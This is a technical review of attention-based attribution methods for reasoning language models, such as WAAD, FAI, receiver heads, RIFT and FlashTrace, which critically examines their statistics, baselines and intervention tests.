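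The deepest layers had the longest average distances, although heads in the same layer differed a lot. The head with the longest reach looked back 14.2 tokens on average, about half the length of a typical sentence in the collection, and focused on single words in repeated phrases. *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* (2023) reports something similar for models that fill in missing words, with some heads having an average distance of more than 12 tokens. The paper takes this as a hint that the models work through longer and longer grammatical spans, but acknowledges that the actual mechanism could be quite different.

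Vig and Belinkov also found an example of a misleading attention pattern. They measured how much of each head's attention connected grammatically related words, such as a verb and its subject. The best head reached 42 per cent, but it attends to the previous token whatever the text, and 42 per cent of neighbouring token pairs in their collection are grammatically related.

Another of their heads gives a real example of the timing problem with WAAD, which is that the attention at a token's position helps predict the next token. In "Australian Maritime Safety Authority (AMSA)", GPT-2 splits the acronym into "AM" and "SA". At "AM", the head attends to "Safety", which is useful for predicting "SA" but comes too late to have helped choose "AM".

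### The sawtooth

In the local heads' averaged map for the problem about Siobhan's jewels, most of the weight lies close to the diagonal, so tokens mostly attend to their near neighbours. Every few tokens, one attends further back, and then the weight returns to the diagonal. The WAAD scores might run 4.0, 1.5, 0.8, 0.5 and then jump to 4.2, which forms a sawtooth pattern when plotted.

Li and colleagues attribute the sawtooth pattern to phrases. After "by the", for example, the model can predict "way" from the nearest words alone. At the start of a new phrase, the nearest words are less useful for predicting what comes next, so the model has to draw on text further back. This is plausible, but heads with a simpler attention pattern would also produce a sawtooth. Suppose a head splits its attention evenly between the current token and the last punctuation mark before it. Over five words after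 a comma, WAAD rises from 0.5 to 2.5. It peaks at 3.0 on the next comma, then falls back to its minimum of 0.5 at the first word of the new phrase.

Real heads may well do some of this, since Li and colleagues observed that commas, full stops and line breaks attract extra attention in many layers and heads. The two explanations predict peaks in different places, so one could test them by counting the peaks that fall on the first word of a phrase. Li and colleagues coloured the tokens of sample solutions by WAAD and report that high-scoring tokens often begin a new chunk of reasoning. They don't give a count, or a rule for what qualifies as a peak or a phrase.

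Even a reliable WAAD peak would not show what a token refers to, because the score measures only how far back the token's attention reaches. If one token gives a weight of 0.3 to "25" and another gives 0.3 to "Aaron", both more than ten tokens back, those weights add the same amount to the two tokens' scores. A pronoun that clearly refers to a name three tokens earlier can have a low score. To find out which word a token attends to, one has to look at the individual weights.

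### Uncertainty at WAAD peaks

The most direct evidence that something happens at WAAD peaks is token entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty about the next token. Over the 70 GSM8K problems, Li and colleagues found that entropy averaged 0.361 at the peaks and 0.239 over all response tokens. If they used natural logarithms, as is usual, 0.239 is the entropy of a choice between two tokens with probabilities of about 94 and 6 per cent, and 0.361 corresponds to about 88 and 12 per cent. The model is therefore less sure at the peaks, but still fairly sure on average.

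Li and colleagues suggest that local ambiguity triggers the look back. But a token's entropy measures the model's uncertainty before choosing it, while its WAAD measures attention one step later. The figures are equally consistent with the model looking back after a hard-to-predict token to work out how to continue. Comparing each token's entropy with the WAAD of the token before it would help separate the two explanations.

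A third possibility is that neither causes the other, and that high entropy and high WAAD occur together because both are typical of sentence openings. The first word of a sentence is hard to predict in almost any text, and it has few useful neighbours to attend to. Testing this would require comparing the entropy at WAAD peaks with the entropy at other sentence openings that have a low WAAD.

The link is also fairly loose. Li and colleagues list how often the peaks of different scores coincide in eight solutions. Their counts add up to 116 of 354 WAAD peaks, about a third, that fall exactly on an entropy peak.

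### How kurtosis picks out receiver heads

The columns of an attention map show which earlier positions later tokens keep attending to. *Thought Anchors* studied this at the level of whole sentences, using 20 solutions that R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model with 1,920 attention heads, wrote for hard maths problems. The solutions averaged 144 sentences of about 29 tokens each.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues first averaged each head's attention weights over all pairs of tokens in every two sentences, which gives a smaller map with one row and one column per sentence. For each sentence, they then averaged the attention it received from sentences at least four places later. Each head thus has one score $x_i$ per sentence, and the kurtosis of these $n$ scores shows whether a few of them stand out:

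$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^4}{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2\right)^2}$$

Kurtosis raises deviations to the fourth power, so large ones count far more than small ones. If a head gives one sentence in twenty a score of 0.10 and the other nineteen 0.01, the kurtosis of its scores is 18. If it gives half of the sentences 0.02 and half 0.01, the kurtosis is 1. Receiver heads are the heads with the highest kurtosis, averaged over the solutions. Bogdan and colleagues mostly used the top 16.

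Kurtosis doesn't depend on the amount of attention, so a head that puts 99 per cent of its weight on the prompt can still be a receiver head if the remaining 1 per cent goes to a single sentence. Sentence position alone can also raise kurtosis. In a text of 144 equally long sentences with no prompt, a head that spreads its attention evenly over all the earlier text has a kurtosis of about 5, compared with 3 for a bell curve, because the first few sentences score much higher than the rest. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that sentence position confounds their receiver-head results.

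Receiver heads seem to be a stable feature of the model. Bogdan and colleagues computed each head's kurtosis separately on two halves of the problems, and the two sets of values correlated at 0.67. The top 16 heads also largely attended to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between pairs. But the correlation between randomly chosen heads was 0.45, so much of this overlap is not specific to receiver heads.

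It is less clear that reasoning models learned this attention pattern in order to reason. When the reasoning and base versions of the Qwen model processed the same solutions, the reasoning model's top-ranked sentences received 1.8 times as much attention as the base model's. The same comparison with a Llama model showed no difference, and Bogdan and colleagues call their conclusion somewhat tenuous.

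*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), a later paper on making a model's reasoning harder to copy, uses the same method but interprets the scores less carefully. It treats the highest-scoring sentences as thought anchors and describes the score as identifying which sentences are influential, but a measure of received attention cannot establish that by itself.

### Do receiver heads and global heads find the same anchors?

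Li and colleagues compared the two versions of FAI and found that 60.8 per cent of the receiver-head peaks were also global-head peaks, whereas 22.4 per cent would be expected by chance. They conclude that the two ways of selecting heads corroborate each other.

The chance figure is too easy to exceed because it assumes that receiver-head peaks are scattered at random over the text. Any two groups of heads in the same model would probably agree more than that, given how well random heads agreed in *Thought Anchors*. Some heads may also belong to both groups, so part of the agreement may come from comparing a map with itself. Li and colleagues don't report how many heads overlap. Computing FAI from a random set of heads that excludes the global heads would give a fairer baseline.

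The chance figure is the share of all tokens that are global-head peaks, so more than one token in five counts as a peak. That seems high, given that anchors are described as a sparse set.

The two papers also differ on what the anchors are. In *Thought Anchors*, receiver heads attend most to sentences that make a plan, express doubt or check earlier work, and very little to sentences that carry out a calculation. Li and colleagues find that high-FAI tokens typically hold intermediate results, which come from calculations. The papers use different models and problems, but averaging attention over each sentence could be enough to explain the conflict. Suppose one number in a 29-token calculation receives a weight of 0.06 and the other 28 tokens receive 0.001 each. The sentence averages about 0.003. A planning sentence whose tokens all receive 0.004 would rank higher, although each of its tokens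 gets less than a tenth of the attention that the number gets. A ranking of sentences is therefore a poor guide to which tokens would score highest.

### Preplan and anchor

Li and colleagues combine the two statistics into one pattern. The model opens a phrase with a preplan token, where it attends further back in the text, and an anchor token appears at the same position or the next one. In the maths solutions they studied, 52.5 per cent of FAI peaks came at or just after a WAAD peak, compared with 36.9 per cent when they shuffled the positions of the peaks.

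The chance level is so high because WAAD peaks are common, so many FAI peaks would fall near one by chance. If "just after" means the next token and no two WAAD peaks are adjacent, a chance level of 36.9 per cent implies that about 18 per cent of all tokens, or one in every five or six, are WAAD peaks.

Nearly half of the FAI peaks don't fit the pattern at all, and some of those that do will fit by accident. For a rough idea of how many, suppose that a fraction $f$ of the FAI peaks always follow the pattern and the others fall at random. Then

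$$f + (1-f) \times 0.369 = 0.525$$

which gives $f = 0.25$. On this simple assumption, the pattern accounts for about a quarter of the anchors. That may still be useful for picking out tokens to train on, but it is a long way from a rhythm that governs the reasoning as a whole.

The evidence for the order of the two peaks is better than the evidence for how often they occur together. The eight solutions above contain 304 global-head FAI peaks. A WAAD peak falls on the same token in 103 cases, one token earlier in 92 and one token later in 29. Shuffled peaks would fall earlier and later equally often, so the imbalance is hard to attribute to chance. In all eight solutions, WAAD peaks come one token earlier more often than one token later.

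But shuffling controls only for the number of peaks. It can move a peak from a line break to the middle of a number, where neither statistic may ever peak. Suppose WAAD and FAI both tend to peak around punctuation, at the start of lines and on words such as "Step" or "So". Their peaks would then occur together more often than chance, even if looking back played no part in producing anchors. These features appear in a regular order in the text, which could also produce the imbalance between earlier and later peaks.

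Punctuation is an especially awkward case. The model predicts the first word of a sentence at the full stop before it, so one would expect it to look back from there. If full stops also attract attention from later text, many of them would count as both preplan tokens and anchors. A stricter test would move each peak only to another token of the same kind, such as a comma to another comma or a line's first word to another line's first word, and measure how much of the excess over chance remains. Leaving out all punctuation would be a quick first test. Li and colleagues do not report either test.

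### Other models, other questions and other layers

Li and colleagues repeated the measurements on Llama 3.1 8B and on CrossThink-QA, a collection of questions from many fields that depend more on knowledge than on calculation. They also computed the scores separately for each third of the layers in Qwen3-4B. Chance levels, or the average over all tokens in the case of entropy, are in brackets:

| Setting | Entropy at WAAD peaks | FAI peaks at or just after a WAAD peak | Receiver-head peaks that are also global-head peaks |
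|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, maths | 0.361 (0.239) | 52.5% (36.9%) | 60.8% (22.4%) |
| Question answering | 0.708 (0.525) | 49.0% (36.9%) | 64.8% (20.3%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.308 (0.240) | 40.2% (30.0%) | 72.3% (24.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B, "top" third | 0.330 (0.239) | 56.9% (35.6%) | 66.5% (16.8%) |
| Qwen3-4B, middle third | 0.300 (0.239) | 51.7% (41.1%) | 51.5% (22.7%) |
| Qwen3-4B, "bottom" third | 0.363 (0.239) | 55.0% (40.3%) | 46.3% (22.6%) |

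All the figures are above chance, so the pattern is not limited to one model or to school arithmetic. But it is weaker elsewhere. By the same rough calculation as before, it accounts for about 19 per cent of the anchors in question answering and 15 per cent in Llama. The replications also use the same definitions and kind of baseline, so any bias from punctuation or line starts would affect them too.

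The table gives the chance level for FAI and WAAD peaks as 36.87 per cent in both maths and question answering. This looks wrong, because the chance level depends on how densely the peaks fall in each set of texts, and the other two baselines differ between the two sets. The maths figure may have been copied into the question-answering entry by mistake, in which case the true excess over chance for question answering is unknown.

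It is also unclear from the layer results whether receiver heads and global heads agree best near the beginning of the network or near the end, because Li and colleagues describe the layers inconsistently. They define the bottom layers as the first third of the network and the top layers as the last third, but when discussing the results, they describe the bottom layers as close to the output and the top layers as coming soon after the input.

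The middle third of the layers is the same under either labelling, and both the entropy difference and the link between FAI and WAAD peaks are weakest there. Yet Li and colleagues take their attention maps for training from these layers, because those maps gave better benchmark scores than maps from the other two thirds. The middle layers are therefore probably useful for training for some reason other than the strength of the preplan-and-anchor pattern.

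## Tests that change a word in the text

The attention maps all come from unaltered runs, so they cannot show whether a solution would have been different without a given token. The most direct way to find out is to change a word and see what happens to the text that follows or to the answer.

### Forcing another word at an anchor

Li and colleagues did this for 70 GSM8K problems with their forced-token test, which tries out the model's top candidates at a position one by one. They tested positions with high FAI and positions with low FAI, and measured the overlap in content words between the new and the old continuation by the Jaccard similarity:

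$$J = \frac{\text{number of distinct words in both continuations}}{\text{number of distinct words in either continuation}}$$

The similarity averaged 0.534 after a change at a high-FAI position and 0.631 after a change at a low-FAI position. If the two continuations have the same number of distinct words, these averages mean that they share about 70 and 77 per cent of those words, respectively. The gap is modest but consistent, with high-FAI positions having the lower similarity in 87.14 per cent of trials. That is 61 out of 70, so a trial is presumably one problem.

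In one problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day, four yogurts cost $5, and the model must find how much he spends over 30 days. Its solution opens with "To determine how much Terry spends on yogurt over 30 days", where the token "much" has high FAI. When "many" replaced "much", the model calculated how many yogurts Terry eats and how many packs of four that makes. It still arrived at 75 dollars, but the similarity was only 0.383. When "long" replaced "much", the model instead calculated how long Terry could eat yogurt for 50 dollars, and the similarity fell to 0.255. Replacing either of two low-FAI tokens in the same sentence made almost no difference. The similarity was 1.000 when "in" replaced "over" and 0.946 when "will" replaced "spends".

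One limit of Jaccard similarity is that it compares words, so it counts the different but equally correct route to 75 dollars in the "many" example as a large change. The text in the two low-FAI examples also changed less than usual, since changing a word at a low-FAI position altered nearly a quarter of the words on average.

### What else differs between the positions

Li and colleagues do not describe matching the high-FAI and low-FAI positions by the model's uncertainty, place in the text or length of the remaining text. A difference in any of these could by itself produce a gap between the two groups.

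Where the model is unsure, its second and third choices are real alternatives. For example, "much", "many" and "long" each begin a different question after "how", while "over" and "in" mean the same thing after "how much Terry spends on yogurt". Forcing the top few candidates therefore changes the meaning more at "much" than at "over", regardless of how much attention "much" receives. Anchors seem to lie near uncertain choices. Of the 304 global-head FAI peaks that Li and colleagues list, 77 fall on an entropy peak, 75 fall one token after and 40 fall one token before. If the two kinds of peak were unrelated, the three counts would be about equal.

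The position of the changed token matters because an early change leaves more room for the solution to go differently. FAI also varies with position simply because of how it is calculated, so the high-scoring and low-scoring tokens may well come from different parts of a solution.

The length of the remaining text affects the Jaccard similarity even when the damage is the same. Suppose a change swaps just one content word in the rest of the solution. If 60 distinct words remain, the similarity is 59/61, or 0.97. If six remain, it is 5/7, or 0.71. High-FAI tokens become denser towards the final answer, so this could account for some of their lower similarity. (It can't explain the yogurt examples, which all come from the first nine tokens.)

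The baseline is also in some doubt. The original yogurt solution came from always taking the most likely token, so forcing the original word again would reproduce it exactly. But the general set-up of the analysis uses sampling at a temperature of 0.7. If the 70 test solutions were sampled this way, they would differ from the original even with no word changed, and the difference would be larger when the tested position is early. Forcing the original token at every tested position would measure how much of the difference comes from sampling.

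A fairer test would pair tokens that differ in FAI but have the same entropy, similar positions in the text and equally different alternatives. If the gap remained, FAI would provide information about which word choices matter beyond what these simpler properties provide.

Even then, the effect may not depend on attention to the anchor. Once "much" is changed to "long", the text soon becomes a different question, and the model would go on to answer that question even if no later position attended to "long" again. Li and colleagues note that the model often attends back to a changed position even when the change looks minor, and they think this explains the large effect. The attention could equally be a by-product, since a word that determines the question is likely to both attract attention and affect the output, even if the attention doesn't cause the effect.

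### Letting the model write another sentence

The sentence resampling in *Thought Anchors* handles the problem of near-synonyms better, because it counts only replacements that differ in meaning. To judge this, Bogdan and colleagues turn both sentences into vectors with a separate language model and require a similarity below 0.8, the median in their data. They then compare the distribution of final answers without the original sentence to the distribution with it, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

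$$D = \sum_a p_{\text{without}}(a)\, \ln \frac{p_{\text{without}}(a)}{p_{\text{with}}(a)}$$

The sum runs over all final answers $a$. If the sentence makes no difference, $D$ is 0. If the model is right 50% of the time without the sentence and 90% of the time with it, and always gives the same wrong answer when it is wrong, $D$ is 0.51.

One of the problems asks how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model first reasons that five digits of four bits each make 20 bits, which is wrong because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. It then writes that it could convert the number to decimal instead, which eventually leads it to the correct answer, 19. The sentence proposing the conversion had the highest importance in the solution, as measured by resampling. Of five alternative sentences that Bogdan and colleagues print, three led to a wrong answer.

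An older method interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. It misses this turning point because the model has announced the calculation but not yet done it. The older method ranks calculations as the most important sentences, while resampling ranks plans and expressions of doubt highest. Both results can be correct, because a calculation may be necessary for the answer yet score low under resampling. If the model has written that it will add 5 to 20, it will write 25 again in nearly every new continuation. Resampling therefore finds the places where the model could have gone another way, and tends to miss results that the model would reach anyway. High-FAI tokens typically hold intermediate results of this kind, so resampling could rate many of them low even if the rest of the solution depends on them.

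Bogdan and colleagues also measure how strongly each later sentence depends on a given earlier one, in two ways. The first uses resampling to measure the change in the probability that a sentence like the later one appears. The second leaves the text unchanged, blocks attention to the earlier sentence in every head and layer, and measures how much the model's predictions for the later sentence's tokens change. Blocking detects only direct dependence, because the model can still attend to any other sentence that repeats the blocked content. It also puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, as Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge, so they check the results against resampling.

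They then compared the two measures with each other and with the attention that sentences receive from receiver heads. A rank correlation of 1 means that two measures put the sentences in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated.

| Measures compared | Average rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver-head attention and resampling | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Receiver-head attention and blocked attention | 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.28 |
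| Blocked attention and resampling, all pairs of sentences | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
| Blocked attention and resampling, pairs fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.40 |

The correlation between receiver-head attention and resampling was positive in 18 of the 20 solutions, so the tendency is real but weak. For roughly bell-shaped data, a rank correlation of 0.22 means that in a random pair of sentences, the one with more attention also has the larger effect about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

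The correlations are weak partly because of noise. With 100 continuations, the standard error is up to 5 percentage points for a sentence's estimated probability and up to 7 for the difference between two such estimates. Discarding replacements with the same meaning increases these errors. For the comparison with receiver heads, Bogdan and colleagues average the absolute effects on sentences at least five places later, so positive and negative errors don't cancel. They consider correlations of this size substantial for such noisy and partly different measures. That is hard to judge without knowing how well two separate rounds of resampling would agree.

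But noise cannot explain every disagreement. Receiver heads give a lot of attention to sentences in which the model checks its work, yet resampling these sentences has little effect on the final answer. They mostly come late in a solution, when the answer may already be settled. A check that confirms the result doesn't change the answer, though later text may still refer back to the check.

### Changing the prompt and keeping the rest

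If an experimenter changes one word, leaves all the others in place, and looks only at the model's next prediction, the effect cannot spread through rewritten text. The change can then reach the prediction only through attention, either directly or through positions in between.

Jin and colleagues tested RIFT, their attention score that follows a single route, in this way. They used three Qwen3 models and one Llama 3.2 model, each with at most 4 billion parameters. The main test had 576 prompts, in nine sets of 64. Of these, 448 are artificial. A typical one mixes entries that pair a key with a letter, such as "river: M", into unrelated prose and asks for the letter of one key. Some need two steps, from a key to a word and from that word to a letter, and others list each key twice with different letters and ask for the first. The remaining 128 are questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, each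 answered by one word from the paragraph.

Jin and colleagues selected 12 words in each prompt and replaced each one twice, with different random words of the same kind. For example, they replaced a letter with another letter and a filler word with another filler word. For the artificial prompts, they measured the change in the model's preference for the right letter over an unused one. For the Wikipedia questions, they measured the change in the log-probability of the right answer. A word's influence is the average size of the changes from its two replacements, and a score does well if it ranks the 12 words in the same order as their influence.

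Such measurements are also noisy. When the same words were replaced in two different ways, the effects had a rank correlation of only 0.59 to 0.71, depending on the set. The attention scores can be judged against this range, whereas *Thought Anchors* has no such standard for its correlations.

### How RIFT finds the best route

RIFT takes the conductances of its wires from the matrices used in attention rollout. In layer $\ell$, the conductance $c_\ell(i,j)$ is half the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$, plus one half if the two positions are the same. A word's score is 1 divided by the lowest total resistance of any route from the word to the answer position.

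In a three-layer model where every position gives itself a weight of 0.6, staying at a position for one layer adds 1/0.8 = 1.25 to the length of a route. If the answer position gives a word a weight of 0.25 in one layer, that step has length 1/0.125 = 8, and the direct route has length 8 + 2 × 1.25 = 10.5. A route through a full stop may be shorter. If the full stop gives the word a weight of 0.5, and the answer position gives the full stop a weight of 0.4 in a later layer, the steps have lengths 4, 5 and 1.25, which add up to 10.25. The word's score comes from the shorter route, so it is 1/10.25, or about 0.098.

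A program doesn't have to try all the routes. It starts at the answer position after the last layer, where the remaining cost is zero, and works backwards with

$$B_{\ell-1}(j) = \min_{i \ge j} \left[ \frac{1}{c_\ell(i,j)} + B_\ell(i) \right]$$

where $B_\ell(i)$ is the lowest cost of getting from position $i$ after layer $\ell$ to the answer. One such sweep scores every word in a prompt. It took 0.9 to 3.4 milliseconds, compared with several seconds for actually replacing each token in a Wikipedia prompt.

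Because resistances are added up, one weak link greatly increases the total. A step with an attention weight of 0.01 adds 200, and strong links elsewhere cannot make up for it. Jin and colleagues hypothesize that this score works because content travels through a few strong routes. They had expected effective conductance, which uses all the routes, to predict influence best, but switched after trying both on other prompts. They fixed the code, the sample sizes and the rule for success before the main test, which makes it less likely that they picked the better score by luck.

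### How well it predicts the effect of a replacement

In the nine sets, RIFT had an average rank correlation of 0.52 to 0.68 with the measured effects. Distance from the answer, attention rollout and attention flow never exceeded 0.37 in any set. The results by task, averaged over models, show more variation:

| Task | Prompts | RIFT | Distance | Rollout | Attention flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
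| One-step lookup | 283 | 0.55 | −0.11 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Two-step lookup | 34 | 0.68 | 0.50 | −0.03 | −0.50 |
| First of two values | 131 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.21 | −0.04 |
| Wikipedia questions | 128 | 0.68 | −0.15 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

Distance does well on two-step lookup only because those prompts put the relevant entries right before the question. Rollout and flow do badly because early tokens have many more routes to the answer than later ones.

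These correlations are much higher than those in *Thought Anchors*, but the task is also easier. Most of the 12 words in an artificial prompt are irrelevant to the question, so a score can do well just by separating the relevant entries from the rest. A score that only marked which entries were relevant would reach 0.65 to 0.70 on the artificial prompts, which is better than RIFT. Among the irrelevant words, RIFT's correlation was only 0.19 to 0.33, although the effects there are small and noisy. On the Wikipedia questions, RIFT did somewhat better than a score that only marked the answer word and the words in its sentence that also occur in the question. RIFT ranked the answer word first in 115 of 128 prompts.

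Jin and colleagues also tested a much simpler attention score. They averaged the attention from the answer position to a word over the heads of each layer, then took the highest average from any layer. This score's correlation with influence was 0.03 to 0.20 lower than RIFT's, which puts it at about 0.38 to 0.60, higher than rollout, flow or distance in every set.

The direct attention weight does nearly as well as RIFT because the best route is usually short. For the word that holds the answer, the route went straight to the answer position in 94 to 100 per cent of prompts. Longer routes may help with other words. In "river: M", for example, the letter's position may attend to "river", and the answer position may then attend only to the letter. In that case, the direct attention weight would not capture the influence of "river".

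Jin and colleagues also tried weighting attention by the length of the value vectors. This didn't help, although one would expect it to, since the attention weight only scales the value vector. With the weighting, RIFT did about as well as before on the artificial prompts, but on the Wikipedia questions its correlation fell from 0.68 to 0.57 for Qwen3 and from 0.67 to 0.65 for Llama. A long value vector may point in a direction that doesn't affect the answer, so its length alone is not a reliable correction.

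The ranking of scores also depends on how the word is altered. When Jin and colleagues measured the response to tiny changes in a word's vector instead of replacing the word, rollout matched or beat RIFT in two of the seven artificial sets. Herasimchyk and colleagues, whose rollout with measured shares fitted average influence well, also used tiny changes. A model's sensitivity to such changes can differ from its response to a different word, so their result doesn't contradict rollout's poor results when words are replaced.

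The experiment was limited to prompts of at most 307 tokens and single-token answers, and its Wikipedia questions were only those that the models answered correctly. The most important limit is that it measured attention only from the position that produces the answer, while FAI averages over many positions, and the word may be irrelevant at most of them. Suppose "monkey" receives a weight of 0.30 from the answer position and 0.002 from each of 90 other positions. The average is about 0.005. A comma that receives 0.01 from all 91 positions would score about twice as high, even if replacing it changed nothing. The success of a direct attention weight in this test is therefore no evidence that FAI would also succeed. One could test this by computing FAI for the same kind of words and comparing it with the same effects.

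### Learning which heads to count

FAI gives every global head the same weight, although some heads may tell us much more about influence than others. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, let measured effects decide. They remove parts of the text, which they call sources, and record how the model's output changes. Then they fit a weight $w_h$ for each head $h$, so that a weighted sum of attention predicts these changes:

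$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_h w_h\, a_h(s)$$

where $a_h(s)$ is the attention that source $s$ receives in head $h$. They learn the weights once and then apply them to new texts without removing anything.

Suppose one head gives source A an attention of 0.6 and source B 0.1, and a second head gives A 0 and B 0.3. With equal weights on the two heads, A scores 0.30 and B scores 0.20. If removing sources shows that the first head's attention is a poor predictor of changes in the output, its weight might fall to 0.1 and the second head's rise to 0.9. A would then score 0.06 and B 0.28.

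Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that attention combined in this way can faithfully predict the effect of removing a source. This makes it harder to claim that attention weights contain no information about influence. It doesn't justify a plain average, however, because the method needs real interventions to learn how much weight to give each head. For FAI, one could fit head weights to the effects of forced tokens in some solutions and test them on others. If a few heads received most of the useful weight, that would be a good reason not to average over several hundred.

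### When the reasoning takes the credit

A model that reasons in writing often no longer needs to read the prompt by the time it answers, and better head weights do not solve this. In the problem about Siobhan's jewels, the prompt gives Raymond 40, and the model writes 20, then 25, then 23. To write 23, it needs the 25 and the 2. Replacing 40 with 60 would change the answer to 33 if the model solved the problem again from the start, but might change nothing if the written steps stayed in place. The 40 influences the answer through the written steps, so a score based only on attention from the final answer credits the 25.

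Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, measured this with an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. The model had to find several facts scattered through a long text, and it answered correctly both with and without reasoning first. They applied AttnLRP, an existing method that passes credit for an output backwards through the network. When the model reasoned first, the share of credit going to text other than the prompt rose from about 80 per cent to over 90. The method also became worse at finding the relevant parts of the prompt. The top tenth of its ranking contained 26 per cent of the relevant prompt tokens when the model answered directly but only 9 per cent when it reasoned first, even though the ranking left out the model's own text.

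FlashTrace, the method that Pan and colleagues propose, deals with this by tracing the credit in more than one step. It starts from a quantity close to FAI. For a span of target tokens, such as the final answer, each head's contribution from position $s$ is

$$F_s = \Big(\sum_{t \in \text{target}} A_{t,s}\Big)\, v_s$$

where $v_s$ is the value vector after multiplication by the output matrix. The sum in brackets is attention received, taken from the same column of the map that FAI averages. FlashTrace then compares the contribution $F$ with the total output $Y$ of the target span. A contribution's score is the amount by which removing it would reduce the sum of the absolute values of $Y$'s entries, or zero if removing it would increase that sum. For $Y = (3, 4)$, the sum is 7. Removing a contribution of (1, 2) leaves (2, 2), with a sum of 4, so the score is 3. A contribution of (−1, −2) has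 the same length but scores zero. Direction therefore counts as well as length, unlike in the value-vector correction that Jin and colleagues tried.

The second pass takes the reasoning tokens as its target and weights each by the credit it got in the first pass. If the first pass gives 7 per cent of the credit to the prompt and 93 per cent to the reasoning, and the second pass moves 40 per cent of the reasoning's credit to the prompt, the prompt ends up with 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.40, or about 44 per cent.

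The gain was largest on an artificial task in which the model follows a variable through a chain of assignments. FlashTrace ranked 51 to 76 per cent of the relevant prompt tokens in the top tenth, compared with 17 to 25 per cent for the best other method. On maths problems, where no list of relevant tokens exists, Pan and colleagues removed the highest-ranked prompt tokens and measured how fast the probability of the original response fell. FlashTrace barely beat the next best method on this measure, called RISE, where lower is better (0.348 against 0.354). The difference was clearer on a related measure, MAS (0.446 against 0.490). The comparisons did not include plain summed attention, so they do not show how much the value vectors add.

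Tracing seems to help whichever score it is used with. *Tokengeist* (2026) applies the same idea to conversations in which a model uses tools, tracing each reply back turn by turn to the messages it came from. On one collection of such conversations, this raised the share of true sources found from 18 to 87 per cent, averaged over models, for both plain average attention and the learned head weights of Cohen-Wang and colleagues. It also raised the share from 39.8 to 76.5 per cent for a score that only compares the meaning of the messages and uses nothing from inside the model. Much of the gain must therefore come from following the chain of steps, which FAI does not do.

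It is less clear how many passes are enough. Pan and colleagues used a single extra pass in all their experiments and found it sufficient. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), a paper on models that also process images, argues that a limited number of passes still gives reasoning tokens credit that belongs to the input, and adds up all direct and indirect paths instead. Rollout and flow strongly favoured early tokens in the tests by Jin and colleagues, so any method that adds up all paths should be checked for the same bias.

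FlashTrace also gives a score of zero to contributions that work against the output. *DeltaTrace* (2026) keeps the sign, so a token can count as evidence for or against a response. With Qwen3.5-9B, it improved on FlashTrace's RISE score in 9 of 13 tasks and on its MAS score in 12. FAI cannot separate evidence for a response from evidence against it, because attention weights are never negative. If later tokens attend strongly to an earlier "20 bits" in a passage that rejects it, FAI rises just as it would if the model had relied on it.

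## Tests that alter attention weights or value vectors inside the model

To isolate the effect of the attention a word receives, an experimenter has to change the attention weights or the value vectors and keep the text as it is, rather than replace the word. Researchers began doing this in 2019 with models much simpler than today's, and the results started a dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's output.

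### Different weights, same prediction

Most of the models in the dispute classified texts, for example by labeling film reviews as positive or negative. They used a bidirectional LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a vector, called the hidden state, for each word. A single attention layer on top gave each word one weight, and the weighted sum of the hidden states determined the prediction. Researchers commonly took the words with the highest weights as the reasons for the prediction.

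Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, first compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. One was the gradient, or how fast the prediction changes with a tiny change in the word's input. The other was leave-one-out, the change in the prediction when the word is deleted. On film reviews, attention and gradients had an average Kendall rank correlation of 0.37, meaning they put about two thirds of word pairs in the same order, compared with half by chance. The correlation with leave-one-out was about 0.30. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, both correlations were below 0.15.

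Attention weights agreed much better with gradients when Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a layer that processes each word separately. On film reviews, the correlation rose to about 0.65. They suspect that the LSTM weakens the agreement because its hidden state at a word such as "waste" can contain information from the whole review. The attention weight then applies to all of that information, although a heatmap of the review shows it on "waste" alone.

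Jain and Wallace then changed the weights of trained models and left the hidden states as they were. In one negative review, the model gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. Shuffling the weights at random changed this by a median of only 0.006. They also searched for weights $\tilde{\alpha}$ as different as possible from the original weights $\alpha$ that would leave the prediction $\hat{y}$ almost unchanged:

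$$\text{maximise } \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde{\alpha}, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat{y}(\tilde{\alpha}), \hat{y}(\alpha)\big) \le 0.01$$

With two classes, the total variation distance (TVD) is the change in the predicted probability. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 for identical sets of weights and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when no word has weight in both sets. The search often found weights with a JSD close to this maximum. In the negative review, it moved the emphasis from "waste" to "was" with almost no effect on the prediction.

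Very different attention weights can give the final layer nearly the same input if the hidden states are similar. Suppose each of three states is a single number: 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9. Weights of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give a sum of 2.00, and weights of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90 give 1.92. The emphasis has moved from the first word to the last, but the sum has barely changed. Mohankumar and colleagues, whose work Bastings and Filippova cite, found that the hidden states of LSTMs are highly similar.

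The one clear exception was recognising diabetes in hospital discharge summaries, where changing the attention weights on positive cases changed the prediction considerably. Jain and Wallace think that a few words are such reliable signs of the disease that the model needs them.

### Erasing the highest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, independently studied the same problem. In classifiers with five or ten classes, they set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1 and ran the final layer again. Without the rescaling, the weighted sum would shrink towards zero in a way that never happened during training.

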